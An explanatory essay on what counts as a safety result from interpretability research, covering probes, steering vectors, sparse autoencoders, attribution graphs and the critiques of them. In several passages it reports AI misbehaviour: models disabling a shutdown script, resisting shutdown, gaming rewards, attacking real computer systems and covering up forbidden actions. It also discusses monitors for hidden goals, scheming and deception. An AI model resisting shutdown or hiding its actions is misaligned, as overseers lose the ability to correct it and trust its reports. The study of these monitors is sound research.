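# What should count as a delivered safety result from interpretability research

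## Two ways of studying a model's internals and five tests of success

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. The field exists because developers don't write the inner workings of a modern language model by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and the finished model can debug software or refuse a request while its developers know little about how it does either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from across the field, lists what researchers want from the work: to monitor models for signs of dangerous behaviour, to change behaviour by editing the mechanisms behind it, to predict what a model will do in untested situations, and to extract knowledge that models have and people lack. The review acknowledges that the field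 still has a long way to go on most of these. Researchers disagree about how much interpretability has delivered for safety so far, and much of the disagreement is about what would count.

This section uses two results as examples, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Google DeepMind trains small classifiers, called probes, to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. A probe takes numbers that Gemini already computes while processing a request and turns them into a score. A high score can trigger a safeguard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built such probes and report that their findings informed the ones now running in the public version of Gemini.

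In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a refusal by the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. They traced the refusal back from its first word (the "I" of "I apologize"), drew a graph of the internal steps that led to it, and then removed key steps to see how the answer changed.

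The probe and the diagram are both interpretability results, but whether both are safety results depends on the test. If the test is whether interpretability has helped to stop attacks, the probe counts and the diagram, which blocks nothing, does not. Someone who worries that a model might behave well for the wrong reasons will find the probe inadequate, because a score for dangerous requests doesn't explain why Gemini acts as it does. Applying any test fairly requires knowing what the methods do.

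### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they change with each token of each prompt. The model's weights are a separate set of numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every user. A real list of activations has thousands of entries, but the examples below use two, with made-up values.

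A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of thousands is a point in a larger space. If the activations for dangerous requests tend to fall on one side of that space and those for harmless requests on the other, a very simple classifier can separate them. That classifier is a linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its defences against dangerous requests, give the basic form:

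$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose training produces $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A request with activation $(2, 1)$ scores $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 0.73 that the request is dangerous. A request with activation $(0.5, 1.75)$ scores $-2$, which gives a probability of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first request but not the second.

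To find $w$ and $b$, researchers collect requests that people have labelled dangerous or harmless, run them through the model and store the activations. They then adjust the probe, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a dangerous example and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. If the labels agree with the probe in the example above, the losses are 0.31 and 0.13. If the first request had been labelled harmless, its loss would be 1.31, and training would push $w$ and $b$ towards values that reduce it.

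Real prompts have many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. Kramár and colleagues use a plain linear probe as a baseline, and it averages the scores. In a long document, averaging can hide one dangerous passage among pages of ordinary text, so some of their own designs pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information in a form simple enough for a linear classifier to detect. The model may not use that information, however. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems, since probes find correlations in the activations that may not cause the model's behavior.

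Steering vectors go a step further and change the activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of the flattering answer and once with the letter of the other. They record the activations at that letter, subtract, and average over all $N$ pairs:

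$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right)$$

While the model writes its answer, they add the vector to its activations $h$, scaled by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Suppose the first pair gives $(3, 1)$ for the flattering answer and $(1, 2)$ for the other, a difference of $(2, -1)$. The second pair gives $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 2)$, a difference of $(2, 1)$. The average is $v = (2, 0)$. The differences in the second number cancel, which is why the method uses many pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an earlier version of the idea, took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ moves an activation of $(1, 4)$ to $(5, 4)$, and $\alpha = -2$ moves it to $(-3, 4)$.

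In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, produces a reply calling this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added, and a reply that does not recommend the diet when the vector is subtracted. Larger multipliers made the text worse, which limits the usable range.

Changing a model's answer by intervening on its activations is better evidence than a correlation, but it needs a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the model. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. It also fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any test results.

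### Sparse autoencoders, features and circuits

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to name the concept in advance. Another approach is to decompose the activations and see what they contain.

Individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer, are hard for people to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model that has more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations. These directions are spread over many neurons and overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

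On this view, the natural unit is the direction, which researchers call a feature. They have never quite agreed on a definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not a human could name them. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion of a feature remains fuzzy.

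A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these directions. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each of a large number of candidate features, setting negative values to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train theirs to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

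$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version $\hat{x}$. The second term penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. The formula includes the length of the direction, $\|d_i\|$, because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

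Suppose an SAE has three directions for two-number activations: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1. It can rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$ perfectly with the first two, at strengths 3 and 4, or with the last one alone, at strength 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.7 for the two-feature version and 0.5 for the one-feature version. Training therefore favours the single feature, and researchers hope that over billions of activations this pressure leads the SAE to learn directions that each stand for one concept.

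Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model and split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features that were mostly easier to understand than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) introduced the same technique independently at about the same time. Templeton and colleagues later applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. The decomposition was far from complete. The features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The team warned against reading much into a deception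 feature, because a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

To explain a model's behaviour, one needs to know how its features connect as well as what they are. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Zoom In*, using an image-recognition network in which detectors for wheels and windows combine to form a detector for cars. They checked their account of one family of features, which respond to curved lines, in seven ways. In the most demanding check, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved largely like the original.

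Language models are too big to analyze by hand in this way, and attribution graphs are an attempt to automate part of the work. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token on its own. Substituting the transcoder for those parts gives a "replacement model" that computes with readable features. Their largest one for an 18-layer test model matched the original's next token on half of the test prompts. For a given prompt, they then add correction terms to close the remaining gap. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

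Each active feature becomes a node in a graph. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, how active the source is, multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. With invented numbers: if a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5. A "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8. The target receives 2.3 in total, about two thirds of it from "Texas". A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They typically discard nine nodes in ten and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. They then group related features by hand.

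Lindsey and colleagues applied this to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out the state and then the capital. The graph contained the two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. This was still only a hypothesis about Claude, because the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

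### Top-down and bottom-up

These tools come from two research traditions, which Bereska and Gavves call top-down and bottom-up. Top-down researchers start from a concept that people care about, such as honesty, and look for it in the activations. Bottom-up researchers start from the components of the network and try to work out what each is for. Top-down work that both reads and changes activations is usually called representation engineering. Bottom-up work is called circuit analysis or mechanistic interpretability, though some writers, including Sharkey and colleagues, use "mechanistic interpretability" for both traditions.

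Probing is the oldest of the methods. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. They wanted to know what the middle layers of image classifiers were doing, and did not address safety. They found that the deeper the layer, the better a probe could predict the right label. In one well-known network, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the end, with almost no increases along the way.

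Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named representation engineering and set out its programme in October 2023, in *Representation Engineering*. They sided with neuroscientists who explain thought by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, rather than by neurons and their connections. To read a concept, they prompt the model with texts that contain more or less of it, collect the activations and find the main direction along which the activations differ. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. To control the model, they add, subtract or remove that direction. For example, removing the direction $(2, 0)$ from an activation of $(1, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$.

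Researchers in the top-down tradition hope their work will be useful soon. Zou and colleagues wrote that much of what circuit analysis promises for safety in the long run "can be addressed today" by working with representations, and they demonstrated the approach on topics including honesty, power-seeking and harmful requests. They also doubted that circuits could ever explain a whole network. Finding a circuit took a lot of manual work, and some networks had kept functioning after researchers deleted entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks depend on precise wiring.

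The bottom-up tradition runs from the 2020 circuits essay through Anthropic's SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 to the attribution graphs of 2025. It aims to reverse-engineer a model well enough to read off what it is doing and why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since turned from this ambition towards more immediate problems. The best argument for starting from the parts is that a model may not use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would carry, but the network used Fourier transforms, a technique from signal processing, and researchers understood this only afterwards. A probe for carrying would have missed this method, just as probes would miss any dangerous tendency that nobody has thought to name.

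I would not make too much of the border, as the tools cross it all the time.

 

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude with directions that an SAE had found, and circuit researchers test their graphs by changing activations, much as representation engineers do. Both groups can also use the ranking of evidence that Zou and colleagues set out. The weakest evidence is a correlation between an activation pattern and a concept. If changing the pattern changes the behaviour, that establishes a cause. If deleting the pattern makes the behaviour fail, that suggests the model needs the pattern, and if restoring it brings the behaviour back, that suggests the pattern is enough.

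### Five tests

That ladder is for judging whether a result is true. People in the field use at least five different tests to decide the separate question of whether a result counts as a delivery for safety.

1. Beating simpler methods: a result counts if the method does a useful job better than the simplest alternative, or equally well for less money. The evidence is a comparison on the same data, and much depends on the choice of alternative, or baseline. In one experiment by Zou and colleagues, the largest Llama 2 chat model picked the true answer to trick questions 29.9 per cent of the time under the standard scoring, while reading truthfulness from its activations gave up to 69.8 per cent. That is a gain of 40 points. But asking the model in words how true each answer was already gave 59.2 per cent, and against that baseline the gain is under 11.

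2. Use in monitoring: a result counts if a developer runs the method on a system in public use to catch misuse or misbehaviour as it happens. Laboratory accuracy is weak evidence here. What matters more is how the method copes with real traffic, how many innocent users it flags, what it costs, and whether it holds up against people who are trying to get past it.

3. Use in audits before release: a result counts if the method helps people who examine a new model to find a problem, or to understand one, before the public gets access. Some of the evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Some comes from experiments in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team looks for it, so that there is a right answer to check against.

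4. A role in safety cases: a result counts if it carries weight in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One can read the argument and ask whether it would still stand with the interpretability evidence taken out. The harder thing to establish is how often the method misses a problem that is there, since a safety case usually has to argue that something is absent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target of this kind when he said that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model.

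5. Scientific insight: a result counts if it reveals something true and new about how models work, even if nobody has a use for it yet. The evidence is of the ordinary scientific sort, such as predictions that survive an experiment and findings that other groups can repeat. The Dallas circuit has some of both. According to *ADAG* (2026), which describes a system for labelling attribution graphs automatically, other researchers have traced very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model. Lindsey and colleagues defend this test outright, on the ground that people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

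## Arguments over which test is right

People who say that a method has delivered may mean that it works on a test, that someone has adopted it, that it has changed a decision, or that it has reduced the risk of harm. Much of the argument over the five tests comes from people switching between these meanings.

A probe for cyberattack requests, like the ones Google DeepMind built for Gemini, can pass some of these tests and fail others. The numbers in this example are invented. In the laboratory, the probe flags 90 of 100 dangerous requests, so it works in testing. But it also flags one harmless request in fifty. A service that handles a million harmless requests a day would turn away 20,000 of them, so the developer does not deploy the probe. Engineers then reduce the false alarms, and the developer puts it into use. Of every 90 dangerous requests it flags, however, an older text filter would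 have blocked 88 anyway, so the probe changes the outcome for only two. The people who sent those two get the help they wanted from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a filter, so the risk is unchanged.

An interpretability method can also change a decision for the worse. For example, a developer might release a deceptive model because the method found no sign of deception.

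Each meaning is harder to verify than the one before. Anyone with the data can rerun a benchmark, and developers' own documents show what they have adopted. Usually only the people involved in a decision know whether a result changed it. Measuring a reduction in risk would require a comparison with a world in which the developer had not used the method, which nobody can observe.

Of the five tests, beating simpler methods concerns only whether a method works. Monitoring concerns adoption and the decisions that follow from it, audits mostly concern decisions, and safety cases concern risk. Scientific insight concerns none of these directly, so its defenders have to argue either that it eventually leads to progress on them or that it matters anyway.

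### The critics

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by the same standard as other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging a model, because they do the same jobs. He thought "interpretability" was not a useful category for an engineer, and that a method should get no extra credit for being difficult or fascinating. He asked people who work on circuits to consider useful things that other methods had already achieved, and to imagine how excited they would be if circuit analysis had achieved them instead. Any extra excitement, he argued, would come from judging circuit analysis by a more lenient standard.

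Casper accepted three kinds of evidence that a tool is useful. The tool can lead to correct predictions about how a model will handle new inputs, guide edits that change what the model does, or let researchers replace a working system with a simpler, reverse-engineered one. The curve detector that Olah and colleagues set by hand is an example of the last kind, though it replaced only one part of a network. In an interview with Filan (2023) about how to tell whether the field was making progress, Casper discussed a benchmark he had helped develop, which measures whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, or hidden behaviours planted in a network.

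He thought that work on inner mechanisms was the key to dealing with failures that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger, such as a model misbehaving only when it meets a rare cue. But he complained that circuit researchers had mostly picked their own examples, studied toy models, relied on large amounts of expert labour and accomplished few useful tasks.

The single curve is hard to fault on fairness, but ranking tools by average score can hide what each one adds. If reading a model's written reasoning catches 90 of 100 planted flaws, and a white-box method catches only 60 but finds 8 of the 10 that the reading missed, the white-box method scores 30 points lower, yet using both catches 98. Casper listed combinations of tools among the things the field neglected, so his standard can handle this case if someone scores the combination.

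Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, made a more sweeping argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through the reasons people give for expecting interpretability to reduce risk and argued that for nearly every one, some other approach would work better. He thought auditing a model for deception through its internals was out of reach. In a later review of the post, he said representation engineering and other developments had made the agenda look more feasible to him, but he stood by what he had written about priorities. New results can settle whether a method is feasible, but whether another researcher should work on it depends on what else that researcher could do.

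Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott offer a more pessimistic critique with a narrower target. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the bottom-up programme rests on the mistaken assumption that a system as complex as a large model has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A model can fill a terabyte, so any such explanation must leave out nearly all of it, possibly including what matters. They point to a series of methods that raised hopes over the years and then disappointed, and they recommend working from the top down.

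Hendrycks also co-wrote the 2023 paper that named representation engineering, so he has a stake in the comparison. The argument about size is a good one against trying to explain a whole network. It is weaker against partial explanations, since an account of why Claude refused one request about bleach can be both short and right. The argument also does not exempt top-down methods from Casper's curve. Most of Zou and colleagues' gain on truthfulness disappeared when it was compared with the baseline of simply asking the model.

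### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was moving away from the ambitious programme of complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on the team, explains that the team was disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including its own, and saw new research opportunities. Models now did things worth investigating, such as recognising tests or gaming their rewards, and researchers had learned to train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw.

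The team's main proposal is a way to tell whether research is making progress. Researchers start with what they ultimately want to do, such as catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. They then choose a stepping stone towards it, which the team calls a North Star, such as being able to identify the hidden goals of powerful future systems. Nobody can test that on systems that don't exist yet, so the researchers pick a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For example, they could train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. A proxy is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the North Star.

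The team's main argument for this is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. That measure improved, but nobody knew what a given amount of error implied, or how small it had to be before an SAE was useful. The team says it learned far more from trying SAEs on actual tasks, where simpler methods often did as well or better, and it cut back its SAE work as a result. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

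The proposal also includes a rule called "method minimalism", under which researchers start with the simplest method that might work and use a complicated one only when simpler ones have failed. The team's example is a study of why models resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it received a warning that it would be shut down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, which looks like self-preservation. White-box methods take a lot of compute on a model of that size, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

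That result covers one model and one setting. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer wording, and the Google DeepMind researchers could not investigate because those models are closed. The team nevertheless concluded that either kind of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove oneself wrong. It had previously believed that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous.

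The team still considers ambitious reverse-engineering a legitimate bet, but wants to judge it, like everything else, by what it makes possible on tasks. The team would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works and would give no credit for a lower reconstruction error alone.

#### Methods and explanations need different evidence

The most useful part of the proposal for judging past work is its distinction between methodology and understanding contributions. A methodology contribution is a better way of solving some type of problem, so it needs a comparison with baselines. An understanding contribution is an insight into some phenomenon, and it needs nontrivial predictions that an experiment has confirmed. It counts as a safety result only if the phenomenon matters for safety.

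One of the team's examples of an understanding contribution concerns reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers compared one with its base model, word by word, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back to correct a mistake. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but often failed to do so at the right points. So they built a hybrid in which the base model did the writing and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The claim was about what training had taught the model, so it doesn't matter that some other statistic might have located the same sentences.

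Predictions must also be hard to satisfy by accident. Researchers in another project used SAEs to find features that seemed to indicate whether a model had any information about a person or thing. Steering with those features made the model invent facts or, in the other direction, answer easy questions with "I don't know." Anyone who searches for vectors that affect whether a model says "I don't know" will find plenty. This result was more convincing because the researchers found the features without looking at whether the model refused to answer.

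The team thinks that most of interpretability's safety-relevant contributions so far are methodological. Today's models differ a lot from the future systems it worries about, so a fact about a current model will often be useless later, but the method that uncovered it might still be useful. The team judges its own work the same way, valuing those features more as evidence that SAEs can find unexpected things than for what they showed about hallucination.

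By the same reasoning, the Dallas circuit did well as an explanation, since its prediction held when researchers intervened on Claude, but how a model looks up state capitals has no bearing on safety. The circuit could therefore count as a safety result only as a demonstration of attribution graphs, and that would require comparing them with methods that find the same two steps with less effort.

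### Curiosity, metrics and Goodhart's law

In a comment under the Google DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of reasoning. He wrote that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest of them will change the world. Newton, he argued, could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it, and would have done worse if he had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Ngo added that he found pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other work in AI safety. Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental steps, and that this kind of curiosity had helped create dangerous AI.

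The post already concedes part of Ngo's point. The team accepts that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that the field does too much of it now, because researchers enjoy it. They also let people follow their curiosity first and find a proxy task afterwards. The remaining dispute is over how long to wait before looking for that task. The team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for one that would confirm the insight, with one extension if none is found. That limit would have cut off a good deal of successful science, and also a good deal of unsuccessful science. Nobody remembers the unsuccessful work, so a list of great discoveries can't show how much of each would have been lost.

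Ngo's objection is also about choosing research, and it mostly doesn't apply to judging finished work. Darwin may have had no theory of how his work on evolution would be useful, but biologists could still check its predictions.

Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, takes a position between the two, which the Google DeepMind authors describe with his help. His team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything on it until they understand it. He finds an objective task useful as a final validation but of little help during the research, and he is wary of concentrating on it too much. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. This gave them their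 first task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind authors think this approach works for Lindsey because his team is among the first to examine each new Claude model and has unusually good taste in problems, advantages they doubt most researchers can count on.

A proxy task also brings a danger of its own. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A simple model shows the mechanism. Let $S$ be a lie detector's score on a benchmark, relative to the average detector, and split it into two parts:

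$$S = T + Q$$

Here $T$ is the detector's real ability to catch strategic deception and $Q$ is what it gains from quirks of the benchmark. If the two parts vary independently from one detector to another and follow normal distributions centred on zero, then the real ability to expect from a detector that scores $s$ is

$$E[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_Q^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. If these are equal, a detector that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better at the real job. Suppose researchers then spend a year competing on the benchmark, and the tricks they find make $\sigma_Q$ three times as large as $\sigma_T$. The same 20-point lead now corresponds to a real advantage of 2 points.

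Google DeepMind researchers give the extreme case of a detector that fires only when a model explicitly admits that it ought to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss any model that deceives more subtly. They advise others in the field to keep attacking their own proxies, test on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. Some supporters of the new approach have objected that this is a good habit rather than a method, because it includes no way to recognise that a proxy has drifted before spending months on it. The objection is sound, and it is especially awkward for safety, where the real target is the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. But it applies at least as much to reconstruction error, and nobody had a clear account of what reconstruction error was a proxy for.

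A different worry is that a metric crowds out understanding altogether. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, describes two scoreboards for interpretability, one for learning something real about a model and the other for improving a chosen number. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but yogesh expects the second to displace the first in practice. Interpretability researchers do extra work to study internals and their competitors do not, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat the competition, whether or not anyone learned anything.

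The example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic presents as a way to translate Claude's thoughts into readable text. One model turns an activation into a description, and another rebuilds the activation from that description. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describing model might add things that aren't in the activation. yogesh concludes that the method may fail both tests, since it doesn't explain the mechanism and might report thoughts that were never there.

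This identifies a real weakness of NLAs, and researchers can investigate it. If a description says that Claude suspects a test, altering the activation accordingly should change what Claude does. The prediction about crowding out is harder to assess, because one published method can't show that metrics decide which research continues. Researchers would need to know which projects laboratories had dropped and why.

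Some researchers still defend the bottom-up programme on its own terms. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 essay that introduced circuits and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that he and others misread the famous examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. When he retrained the old image-recognition network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

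He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one job". If it holds up, it removes one reason for pessimism about reverse-engineering, since researchers could study networks directly without first training an SAE to untangle them. Hendrycks and Hiscott could still answer that being able to read each of a network's billions of parts does not make the whole network understandable. By the Google DeepMind team's standard, it is a reason to try again on tasks but not yet a practical benefit.

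### Anthropic's change of direction

A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic made a similar one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term, bottom-up effort to understand models fully. Over the past year, its priorities have shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that models do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic science, including work describing a model's cognition at levels other than that of its smallest parts.

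One of his reasons is that reading what models write may soon reveal less about them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that there is now more to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

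The point about written reasoning complicates the advice to start with simple methods. Researchers solved the shutdown puzzle in 2025 by reading the model's reasoning, and this is the simple baseline that white-box methods often have to beat. If later models write down less of their reasoning, the baseline will get weaker, and a white-box method that once lost to it could win without having improved. A result from the first test may therefore not hold for later models.

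The two announcements report changes of priority, which don't prove that bottom-up interpretability failed. A team sets priorities by what it expects from its next year of work, given its skills and the problems in front of it. It might leave a programme because the programme failed, because it produced tools that are ready to use, or because something more urgent came up. Google DeepMind's researchers say that progress disappointed them, and they give reasons that others can examine. The first reasons Lindsey gives are about new needs. Neither announcement changes the results of earlier experiments, such as the finding that Claude answers "Sacramento" when researchers swap the features.

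The announcements do make it look unwise to base a safety plan on reaching full understanding within a few years, because two well-resourced teams that had pursued it, with direct access to leading models, no longer make it their main aim. Their judgments aren't independent, however. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, and its opening example is his own team's work on suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested.

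### Who gets the credit

People who agree that a result counts may still disagree about which research tradition should get credit for it. On Casper's view the question doesn't matter, and the Google DeepMind researchers likewise say they don't care what anyone calls their work. But it matters to funders and students, who have to choose between traditions. There are at least three rules for assigning credit, and which tradition gets credit for the linear probe depends heavily on the rule used.

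#### By technique

Under this rule, only what the method does matters. Google DeepMind researchers offer a grid for it, which sorts work by whether the method uses a model's internals and whether the aim is to explain behaviour. The examples in the table are discussed above.

| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability: the Dallas circuit | "Model internals": a probe that screens requests |
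| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | Black-box interpretability: the shutdown study | Ordinary machine learning: fine-tuning on better data |

Under this grid, the probes used to safeguard Gemini are not interpretability, because nobody uses them to explain anything. Alain and Bengio's 2016 probes belong in the top left cell because their purpose was understanding, even though the technique is much the same. The division into top-down and bottom-up is more consistent. A probe starts from a concept the researcher has named, so the top-down side gets the credit in both cases.

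#### By people

This rule credits a result to the tradition that trained the researchers. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who led the work on Gemini's probes, both belong to the mechanistic interpretability team and signed its December 2025 post, so a top-down tool counts as a success for a bottom-up team. The team makes a similar argument about steering against evaluation awareness, which it describes as best done by mechanistic interpretability researchers "despite not being mech interp". People who have spent years working with activations may well spot uses for them that others miss. But the tradition would get no credit for an identical probe built by a security engineer. The credit is justified only if the probe would have come later, or not at all, without these researchers.

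#### By intellectual ancestry

Under this rule, credit goes to whatever earlier work made the result possible. Gemini's probes trace back to Alain and Bengio, who published in 2016. That was four years before the circuits essay and seven before representation engineering had a name, so neither tradition invented the probe. But a linear probe is a logistic regression, which statisticians were using long before anyone applied it to the inside of a language model. Without an agreed stopping point, almost anyone can get the credit.

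Each rule suits a different decision. An engineer choosing a tool should go by technique, and a company deciding whether to keep a team should look at what its people have done. Ancestry matters most for funding basic research, and Ngo's argument depends on it because he expects useful things to come from work done without a practical use in mind. The linear probe is a fair example. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand image classifiers, and ten years later developers use the same idea to screen requests for help with cyberattacks.

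## Benchmark comparisons with simpler methods

The linear probe has also become the baseline for newer interpretability methods, and most have not matched it. But researchers make two different kinds of comparison, and people often cite the result of one as if it settled the other.

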